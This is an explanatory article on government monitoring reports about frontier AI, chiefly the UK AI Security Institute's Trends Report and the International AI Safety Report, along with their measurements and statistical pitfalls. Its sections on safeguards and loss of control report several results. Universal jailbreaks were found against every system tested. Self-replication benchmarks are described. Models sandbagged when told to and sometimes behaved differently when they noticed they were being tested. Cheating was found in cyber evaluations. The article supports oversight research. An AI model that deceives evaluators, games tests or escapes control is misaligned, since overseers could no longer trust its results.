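# Government monitoring reports on frontier AI capabilities

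## What are government monitoring reports on AI capabilities?

Government monitoring reports on AI capabilities are recurring publications by states, or by experts working at the request of states, that describe what the most advanced AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. The first appeared in 2024. The two main series are the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A United Nations scientific panel published its first assessment in July 2026. The reports are not binding. The two main series provide evidence to ministers, officials and the public and, by their own account, make no policy recommendations.

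### Why officials wanted evidence of their own

Until 2023, an official who wanted to know what a new AI model could do mostly had to ask the company that built it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then the UK's prime minister, argued that governments should test models themselves for this reason. He said the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which were competing to build the best models quickest and did not always understand what their models might become capable of. Governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework", he said. He also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

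*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the founding document of the body the UK government set up to test advanced AI. It says that companies followed no common standard in their safety research, that most tests of the strongest systems took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which governments hold. The government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

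The government was short of AI researchers as well as data. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

Sunak also used the need for evidence to argue against early legislation, asking in the same speech how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government accordingly gave the institute no regulatory powers. The institute does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. A sceptic could see this as a justification for delay. In 2023, the government's response was that the findings would inform the eventual rules.

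One country's tests alone would not produce findings that other governments accepted, so Sunak also proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The occasion was the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Countries there agreed a joint declaration on the safety of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They also agreed to support an international "State of the Science" report, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the writing.

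### Measurement reports and synthesis reports

The institute produces measurement reports, based mainly on tests it ran itself, while the international panel produces synthesis reports, which weigh evidence that other people have published.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is a measurement report based on two years of the AI Security Institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems, in fields such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. Researchers normally ran each task ten times per model, and they warned readers that the report is not a literature review. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as staff explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

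The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, synthesises existing research. Over 100 experts guided or contributed to it. It covers more than any one laboratory's tests, including labour markets, scams, human autonomy and how companies manage risk, as well as AI capabilities.

The difference determines how far a reader can check a claim. AISI withholds details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse and does not name the models behind its charts, so outsiders have to take much of its reporting on trust. But AISI can test matters that few private researchers could, and can repeat the same test on successive generations of models. Readers of the synthesis can trace a claim to its reference, but the synthesis can be no more current or sound than the studies it cites, some of which come from the developers. For example, Bengio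 and colleagues rely on security analyses by AI companies for their statement that attackers now use AI in real cyberattacks. On this point at least, readers still face the dependence on AI companies that Sunak complained of.

In practice, the two kinds of report overlap. AISI used outside data to estimate how far freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones. The data came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks them. The UK government also expected from the start that AISI's research would feed into the international report. Agreement between the two series is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent series would be.

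### Who commissions and writes them

"Government-run" fits the Trends Report exactly and the international report only in part.

AISI is part of DSIT (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its founding paper had already included both safety and security in its scope. Government staff ran the tests for the Trends Report and wrote it, and DSIT announced it.

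AISI promised more editions without saying when. It wrote that it aimed to publish regularly, and the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the report as becoming a regular publication. AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, still shows one edition. AISI has since published its findings as separate posts on single models or questions.

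The *International AI Safety Report* is government-commissioned but independently written, although the assurance of independence comes from the report's own team. The UK government commissioned it, the Crown owns the copyright, the second edition bears a DSIT series number, and AISI staff run its secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. More than 30 people wrote it, mostly from universities and independent research institutes, and they had full discretion over the content. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations gave technical feedback only. The panel list names 29 countries, including China but not the United States, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN.

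This series began with an interim edition in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Each came shortly before an international AI summit (in Seoul, Paris and India respectively), so the summits seem to have determined the timing. Bengio soon found a yearly report too slow. In the foreword to the First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that the field can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, so shorter reports would appear between full editions. The first was published on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The foreword does not specify an interval for later updates. The second full edition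 came out on 3 February 2026, the date of AAP's announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The United Nations has the firmest timetable of the three. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of independent experts from all five UN regions. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. It also plans shorter thematic briefs and another annual report, which is meant to inform the follow-up conference in New York in May 2027. Bengio is involved in this series too, and he and the journalist Maria Ressa signed the message that accompanied the release.

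| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute and proposes an international scientific report | Sunak |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park; launch of the AI Safety Institute | UK government; UK government |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* | AI Security Institute |
| 20 May 2024 | AISI's first public evaluation results, on models already available to the public | AI Security Institute; AI Security Institute |
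| January 2025 | First full *International AI Safety Report* | Australian government |
| 14 February 2025 | AISI becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk | Australian government |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | Bengio and colleagues |
| 18 December 2025 | First *Frontier AI Trends Report* | UK government |
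| 3 February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report* | AAP |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report of the UN panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| July–October 2026 | AISI posts on single models, including Kimi K3 (jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI) and GPT-6 Astra | AI Security Institute |

### The terms the reports share

In these reports, "frontier AI" mostly means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, from writing text to fixing software. A model at the frontier in one edition may be unremarkable by the next. UK officials acknowledged in 2023 that the term is contested, and used it for the cutting edge of the technology.

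An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with no pass mark. Some evaluations are lists of questions that software marks automatically, while others are trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets testers compare one model with another. The First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reported that the best models solved almost none of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by the time of writing in 2025. It cautioned that test questions can end up in the data a model learns from, which inflates its score, and that success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remained low.

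An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same test. It gives a model's score a point of comparison, but differences reported as percentages can mislead. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on biology questions that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had made deliberately hard. AISI researchers reported that the best models beat that baseline by about 60%, meaning 60% of 38, so the models scored about 61%.

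A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers collect tasks of many lengths, establish how long each would take a skilled person, run the model on all of them, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at over two hours with 50% reliability, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The later figure is shorter even though the systems had not got worse, because "reliably" suggests a higher required success rate, which shortens the horizon. The reports usually express progress as a doubling time. If a one-hour horizon doubles every eight months,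 it reaches eight hours after two years.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools or helps it split a job into steps. Two honest testers can get different scores from the same model because they use different scaffolds. After two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's scaffold, AISI's staff raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model itself.

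Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. Developers of open-source models also release the code and training data. Outside testers can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, but people who want to misuse it can also get access. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer.

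Most of the strongest models are closed, and testing them before release depends on the developer's consent. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, joined governments in a session on safety testing at Bletchley. When a developer agrees, AISI accesses the model through the company's own connection, sometimes weeks before public release and sometimes with safeguards that differ from those on the released version.

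## What did the UK's Frontier AI Trends Report measure and find?

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Almost every capability AISI tracked improved over that period, and in several tests models overtook human specialists. But the tests are narrower than the headlines based on them suggest, and in a few places the report's summary goes beyond what its charts show.

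### Why AISI chose these domains

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose its domains by the harm they might lead to. *Our Research Agenda* looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes notably worse, and that a government-backed organisation is well placed to reduce. These criteria favour rare, severe harms over common, modest ones. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the British technology trade association techUK, the institute's new name in February 2025 came with a sharper focus on security, and the agenda followed in May.

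The agenda named six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence, and societal resilience. The Trends Report covers all of them in some form except criminal misuse, such as fraud. It has no indicator for that domain, although AISI was already testing whether models would comply with criminal requests. AISI also reported on safeguards and open models, since a dangerous ability matters more when anyone can access it.

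Most of the indicators are proxies. AISI cannot let a model attack a real company, so it uses a controlled setting to measure skills that an attacker would need.

### Software tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model well-specified programming jobs to complete without help. Experts estimated how long each job would take a skilled person, and AISI sorted the jobs into three groups: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. This measure is a proxy for autonomy, meaning how much work a system can complete without human direction. AISI reports that the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on the longest jobs in late 2023, and that the average was 42% by mid-2025.

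That is a large change in under two years, but it applies to tasks that were already clearly defined. Programmers spend much of their time working out what needs to be done, which these tasks leave out.

AISI also looked at how much of the progress came from scaffolds. On the software problems of SWE-bench, it compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the same model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The better scaffold produced higher success rates throughout, and in late 2024, when the gap was widest, it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new, stronger model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so testing only with basic scaffolds would have underestimated the best available agents by about a generation.

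The gap had begun to close by the time of the report, and the AI Security Institute could not tell why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may have been running out of hard problems, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the latest models.

### Cyber security

AISI's cyber tasks test skills that both attackers and defenders use, such as finding weaknesses in code. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to complete it. The lowest level suits someone technical with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of professional experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten.

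In late 2023, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By the third quarter of 2025, they averaged 50%. The report's summary starts the trend in early 2024, at just over 10%. The AI Security Institute's charts show that models first averaged above 20% on the lowest-level tasks at the end of 2022 and on apprentice-level tasks at the end of 2024, and that a model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025.

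The expert-level result shows that one model completed at least one expert-level task, not that models work at the level of someone with ten years of experience. The UK government's press release described the task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", but AISI defines expert level as ten years or more. AISI was also inconsistent about apprentices, putting them at under one year of experience in its list of milestones and at one to three years in its glossary.

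The difficulty levels of the cyber tasks are based on judgement. The May 2025 research agenda listed checking these tasks against human performance as work still to do, and the Trends Report contains no human scores for them. In chemistry and biology, by contrast, AISI had people take the same tests as the models. The rise from 9% to 50% is therefore better evidence than the "apprentice-level" label.

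AISI also measured cyber progress as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in expert working time, that the best models had a 50% chance of completing. This rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress could have been faster. In May 2026, AISI wrote in *Updates on AISI's work* that the doubling had sped up.

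Better scaffolds made models more efficient as well as more capable. Besides the gain of nearly ten percentage points already described, AISI's improved scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the older one to reach a 25% success rate.

The weakest results came from a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model must complete a chain of actions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on the first three of the range's nine checkpoints. Models increasingly reached the easiest one, which AISI rated at the lowest skill level, but rarely reached the other two, which it rated apprentice level. AISI scored each checkpoint in isolation, so models did not have to string the steps together.

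This was the most reassuring finding in the cyber chapter in December 2025, but it was soon out of date. A year later, two OpenAI models solved the hardest cyber range AISI had built so far, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI measured knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge of the field. Specialists scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the biology specialists, which works out to a score of roughly 23%. They passed the biology specialists in the first quarter of 2024 and scored 60% higher than them in 2025. In chemistry, models passed the specialists in the third quarter of 2024, and their lead was smaller.

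AISI's definition of a specialist weakens the comparison a little. It covered people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about running an experiment. AISI did not report how many specialists were of each kind, so a reader cannot tell how much this lowered the specialist baseline.

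Knowledge is only part of laboratory work, so AISI tested three more practical skills.

The first was the design of plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Models had to find the right DNA sequences in online databases. When AISI told them which sequences to fetch, the best models reached 100%. They were also improving when they had to work out for themselves which sequences the design needed. They still failed to complete a whole design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI estimated that AI help might cut the work from weeks to days, but the report contains no timed comparison.

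The second skill was writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI chose one task each from bacteriology, virology and chemistry and had an AI judge score the results out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful, a check that few benchmarks include.

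AISI also studied whether AI models help people without scientific training write a protocol for recovering a virus. One group used AI models and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that just over half of the AI group succeeded. If half the internet group had succeeded, about four in five of the AI group would have. The effect is clearly positive, but its practical size is unknown because the AI Security Institute did not publish either group's success rate or the number of participants. The study also assessed only written work.

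The report has weaker evidence on actual laboratory work. AISI wrote that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures but said it hoped to publish more of this research. The link between heavier use and success may partly reflect determination, since more determined novices would probably ask the model more questions. The UK government's press release nonetheless described systems as helping non-experts succeed at lab work that would previously have been "out of reach", which is a strong reading of unpublished results.

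Troubleshooting, the third skill, means working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Specialists scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested beat them. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the specialists', which works out to about 83% on the biology questions. AI judges marked these answers too, and AISI acknowledged that checking such judges remained a significant part of its work.

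Novices in a laboratory often cannot describe what they see, so AISI built a version of the test with photographs, for example of a contaminated dish or an instrument reading. The specialists scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks. Until 2025 the models' advice was far worse than a doctoral student would have given. In the second quarter of 2025 a model beat the specialists for the first time, on two of the three tasks. This result seems the most relevant to misuse of any in this domain, because beginners have long failed partly for lack of practical knowledge that is hard to put into words.

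### Safeguards

Besides testing what models can do, AISI tests how hard it is to make them do something their developers have forbidden. Its specialists act as attackers, and AISI measures how many hours they need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. They found one for every system they tested.

The report's main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the specialists needed 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. Their technique worked 98% of the time on the earlier system and 89% on the later one. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its own staff.

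The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The comparison rests on just two systems, and AISI did not identify them or say whether the same company built both. It also concerns biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended categories. A wider set of tests by the AI Security Institute shows how uneven protection was:

- Two recent models from different developers differed more than tenfold in the time needed for the same category of request. The weaker one held out for 30 minutes.
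- On a single model, biological requests took five hours and other harmful requests 10 minutes.
- An open-weight model held out for 20 minutes, against five hours for a well-defended closed one.

AISI found that a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted misuse. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks on that model in a public competition to attack AI agents. The R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This fits the uneven results above, although a correlation across models cannot establish it.

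Safeguards may be worth having even if they eventually fail. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so sooner or later a model without safeguards will have it. The AI Security Institute argued that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay that point and give governments and defenders time to prepare.

### Loss of control

AISI also tracks abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control. AISI called this possibility uncertain, but many experts take it seriously. The main indicator is self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, tests systems on simplified versions of the steps in self-replication, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider.

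The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. These figures come from 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, which the summary doesn't mention, and AISI did not explain why it chose those 11.

Scores also varied across the skills included in the average. The highest scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 84% for obtaining computing power and 80% for obtaining a model's weights, but 46% for replicating onto new machines. The best score for keeping a copy running there was 70%. AISI described models as struggling with the last two stages, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% score unless most other models scored much lower. In a real attempt, a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, and AISI judged that current models were unlikely to manage this.

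RepliBench measures only ability, not inclination, because AISI sets the model the task. The same limit applies to AISI's experiments on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations old, can sandbag when told to. To find out whether models do it unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. The monitor found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

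This is moderately good evidence about the models of 2025. The monitor can catch only what a model writes down or reveals in its answers, and AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. The UK government summarised the findings by saying that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in AISI's tests. By July 2026, AISI was reporting that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

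A third set of autonomy tasks covers simplified AI research, because a system that does this work well might speed up the development of its successors. AISI charted progress on these tasks but did not discuss the results in the text.

### Effects on society

For its societal indicators, AISI mostly studied people and public data instead of testing models on tasks. It said it left out broader economic and environmental effects because it covered only effects closely tied to what models can do.

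The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s research on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured people's views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model. Larger models changed people's views more. Extra training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size, and it allowed small open models to rival much larger commercial ones. Prompting models to use many facts made them more persuasive but also more often wrong. AISI claimed that increasing a model's size also reduces accuracy, but its own chart shows mixed results, and among the open models that AISI had tuned itself, the larger ones were more accurate.

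In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with AI gained almost exactly as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. AISI noted that other studies had found that AI increased belief in misinformation. The report's summary refers to "increasing use" of AI for political research, but the survey was done only once, so it cannot show an increase.

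The emotional indicator has the same limitation. AISI surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third". General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT made up 58% of the products people named, so most of this use involves tools that weren't designed for it.

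AISI also examined a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During one service outage, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate, and many people described symptoms such as anxiety or lost sleep. This shows that some users are strongly attached, but not how many, because people who post during an outage are the ones who mind most.

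The last societal indicator concerns finance. AISI graded more than 1,000 finance-related MCP servers, connectors that let AI systems use outside tools, on a five-level scale. The scale runs from letting a system read only trusted data, such as share prices, to letting it act without restriction. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new servers let AI systems take actions such as transferring money, with the sharpest rise in the final month.

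The AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised this as agents being "increasingly entrusted" with high-stakes activities. The data are public listings, and AISI did not verify the publishers' claims about their tools. The listings show that developers are offering such connectors, but give little idea of how much money moves through them.

### Open models

AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones by counting the months until an open model matched the score of each leading closed model in its outside data. The most recent lag was about four months on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding. It was about eight months on METR's time-horizon tasks, which AISI treated as an upper bound. The longest lags on the two measures were 18 and 21 months.

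The gap had narrowed for a year and a half before January 2025, but the two measures give different results for the period after that. The AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that developers of open models may tune them for well-known benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, or that open models may be worse at long tasks. Under either explanation, the eight-month figure is the better guide for someone worried about agents acting on their own. AISI has since measured the gap with its own cyber tests.

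### What AISI left out

The Trends Report's largest omission is the economy. It has no indicators for jobs, wages or productivity, even though the government presented AI as central to its plans for growth. The web version's reference list includes a Stanford study of AI and employment and a UK government study of AI's impact on jobs, but the text mentions neither. They may be left over from a passage that the AI Security Institute (AISI) cut. In February 2026 AISI published a separate pilot study of productivity in common workplace tasks.

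AISI also left out the names of models and companies because it wanted to show general trends, not to rank developers. The report shows that one developer's safeguards held out more than ten times longer than another's, but customers cannot use that to choose between them.

The third omission is forecasts, though AISI was less strict about this one. It told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but wrote in the introduction that the trend could plausibly lead "in the coming years" to what many would accept as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In a companion post, AISI wrote that the trends were not guaranteed to continue but that people must take the possibility seriously. It attached no probability or date to either statement, so nobody can later check whether they were right.

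Officials also made clear that the report does not assess the risks AI poses today. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised an authoritative picture of what frontier AI "can and cannot currently do", but the claim about what it cannot do is doubtful. AISI acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do, since it often lacks the means to adapt a model and does not always build a special scaffold for it. Success in these tests is therefore good evidence that a model has a skill, while failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

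| Indicator | First value | Latest value | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of more than an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% (mid-2025) | AISI tests; experts estimated task length |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (third quarter of 2025) | AISI tests; no human baseline |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No success before 2025 | First success (second quarter of 2025) | AISI tests; no human baseline |
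| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) | AISI tests; experts estimated task length |
| Cyber range | No earlier figure in the text | Easiest of three checkpoints increasingly solved, the others seldom | AISI simulation |
| Biology questions | About 40% below specialists (2022) | About 60% above (2025) | AISI tests; specialists scored 38% |
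| Chemistry questions | Below specialists until the third quarter of 2024 | Above specialists | AISI tests; specialists scored 48% |
| Laboratory protocols | Not feasible before late 2024 | Feasible | AI-marked scores; laboratory checks on some |
| Novices' odds of writing a feasible protocol | Single study | 4.7 times those of an internet-only group | Comparison of two groups of people |
| Troubleshooting from text | Below specialists until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above | AI-marked answers; specialists scored 38–44% |
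| Troubleshooting from images | Below specialists until 2025 | Above them on two of three tasks | AISI tests; specialists scored 42–64% |
| Expert time to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, six months later | AISI attacks on two systems |
| Link between capability and robustness | Single analysis | R² = 0.097 | Public competition data |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) | 11 of AISI's 20 evaluations |
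| Unprompted sandbagging | Single analysis | None found in over 2,700 transcripts | Automated search of test records |
| Persuasion | Not tracked by date | Rises with model size and targeted training | Experiments with people |
| Emotional or social use of AI | Single survey | 33% in the past year | Survey of 2,028 UK participants |
| Finance connectors that let AI act | Smaller share (December 2024) | Larger share (July 2025) | Public listings; claims unverified |
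| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 18 and 21 months at the longest | Four to eight months | External data from Artificial Analysis and METR |

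## How are test results turned into trends, and what can distort them?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) turns test runs into a trend by averaging each model's success over a set of tasks, keeping the best score to date, and plotting it against the model's release date. Every step involves a choice that can make progress look faster or slower than it was. AISI has studied several of these choices, mostly after it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

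### From ten attempts to a score

AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at every task, but it gave 20 for the laboratory questions with photographs. If three of ten attempts succeeded, the model's success rate on that task was 0.3. AISI then averaged these rates across a group of tasks to get the score in its charts. According to AISI's list of posts, in 2026 it released a tool called optstop that repeats a task until the estimated result is stable, so later results may not use a fixed number of attempts.

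An average success rate does not show how the successes are spread across tasks. In 2025 the best models averaged 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. They might have solved half of the tasks every time and the rest never, or solved every task half the time. If a model solves every task half the time, an attacker who makes five attempts at a task will succeed at least once in 97% of cases, but more attempts will not help with a task the model never solves.

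As of July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) still scored its cyber tasks separately at four levels, based on the experience a person would need to complete them. It defined the levels partly with attackers in mind. In its glossary, the apprentice level covers opportunistic cyber criminals and less skilled hackers for hire, and the practitioner level covers people who develop ransomware. Each level has its own line on the chart, and the height of each line depends on how AISI labelled the tasks. If AISI moved the few expert-level tasks that models have solved down to practitioner level, the expert-level milestone of 2025 would disappear without any change in the models.

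The AI judge uses two grading models to mark laboratory protocols out of ten. AISI did not report how many protocols it tested in a real laboratory to check the marks, or whether any of those had low marks. It would need to test low-scoring protocols to show that the scale separates workable protocols from unworkable ones.

AISI does not combine these results into a single overall level. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a combined index can include more tests, but its units mean nothing outside the index. AISI's separate charts are easier to interpret, but they cannot show how much AI has improved overall.

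### Scores relative to specialists

In chemistry and biology, AISI mostly plots how far a model scores above or below human specialists. A biology score 60% above the specialists' 38% is about 61% correct (38 × 1.6 = 60.8). Someone who misread the 60% as percentage points would get 98%.

The relative scale also has a different maximum on each test. A model that answered every biology question correctly would score 163% above the specialists, but on the photograph task where specialists scored 64%, a perfect model would score only 56% above them. A 50% lead is therefore a middling result in biology (57% correct) but a nearly perfect one on that photograph task (96% correct), so the heights of lines from different tests are not comparable.

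The result also depends on who the specialists were. If a stronger group had scored 44% in biology, the same models would have been 38% ahead of them and would have overtaken them later. A weaker group makes the models' lead look larger and makes them appear to overtake the specialists earlier, but it does not change how the models rank against each other.

### What the error bars cover

AISI calculates its error bars with the standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model's success rates on four tasks are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.45. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.35, and dividing by three (one less than the number of tasks) gives a variance of about 0.117, or a standard deviation of about 0.34. Dividing that by the square root of four gives a standard error of about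 0.17.

The range within two standard errors of the mean is 0.11 to 0.79, so we can learn very little about the model from four tasks. A hundred tasks with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. Extra attempts at the same four tasks would barely reduce it, since most of the spread comes from differences between the tasks.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many sets contain families of similar tasks, and a model that solves one will often solve the others. Ten near-copies of a task provide little more information than one, but the formula counts them as ten. AISI had already published HiBayES, a statistical method for such nested data, in May 2025, but used the simpler formula in the report. The error bars also leave out uncertainty in the human baseline, mistakes in grading, and the effect of the scaffold and the computing budget. They do not measure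 whether the tasks resemble the work of a real attacker or chemist.

The error bars overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. When two models take the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so the difference between the models is more certain than either score. This is one reason to trust the direction of AISI's trends more than any single point on them.

### The best-so-far line

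AISI's charts show a stepped line that rises only when a model beats every earlier one, so it cannot fall even when newer models get worse at something. In July 2026, AISI researchers reported in *More compute, more capability* that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The line also favours lucky results, because a model that happened to do well in its ten attempts is more likely to set a record. That bias is probably small where AISI used many tasks.

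The dates assigned to scores can also distort a trend. AISI plots each score at the model's first release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. Later versions can be considerably better. For example, AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. Plotting a later version's score at the earlier date makes old models look stronger than they were and makes progress since then look slower than it was. AISI acknowledged this in the report's appendix.

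### Doubling times

To turn a rising line into a doubling time, one can compare two points:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(final value ÷ initial value)

If AISI's cyber horizon grew from exactly 10 to exactly 60 minutes over the 30 months to mid-2025, its doubling time was 30 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or 11.6 months. AISI's published figure was roughly eight months.

The two figures are compatible, because the horizon started below ten minutes and ended above 60. Doubling every eight months produces about 13-fold growth in 30 months, for example from five minutes to 67. AISI also fitted an exponential curve to the strongest models at each date, and a fitted curve need not pass through the first or last model.

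Extending the trend for three years gives about 23-fold growth if the doubling time is 8 months and about ninefold growth if it is 11.6 months. Readers cannot derive AISI's rate from the rounded values in its summary.

A trend fitted to a handful of models can also depend heavily on one of them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI checked for this when it revised its estimate to 4.7 months in 2026. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI still called the exponential curve an imperfect model and said it was not a prediction.

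### Fitting a time horizon

The horizons come from another fit. AISI took the method from METR, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

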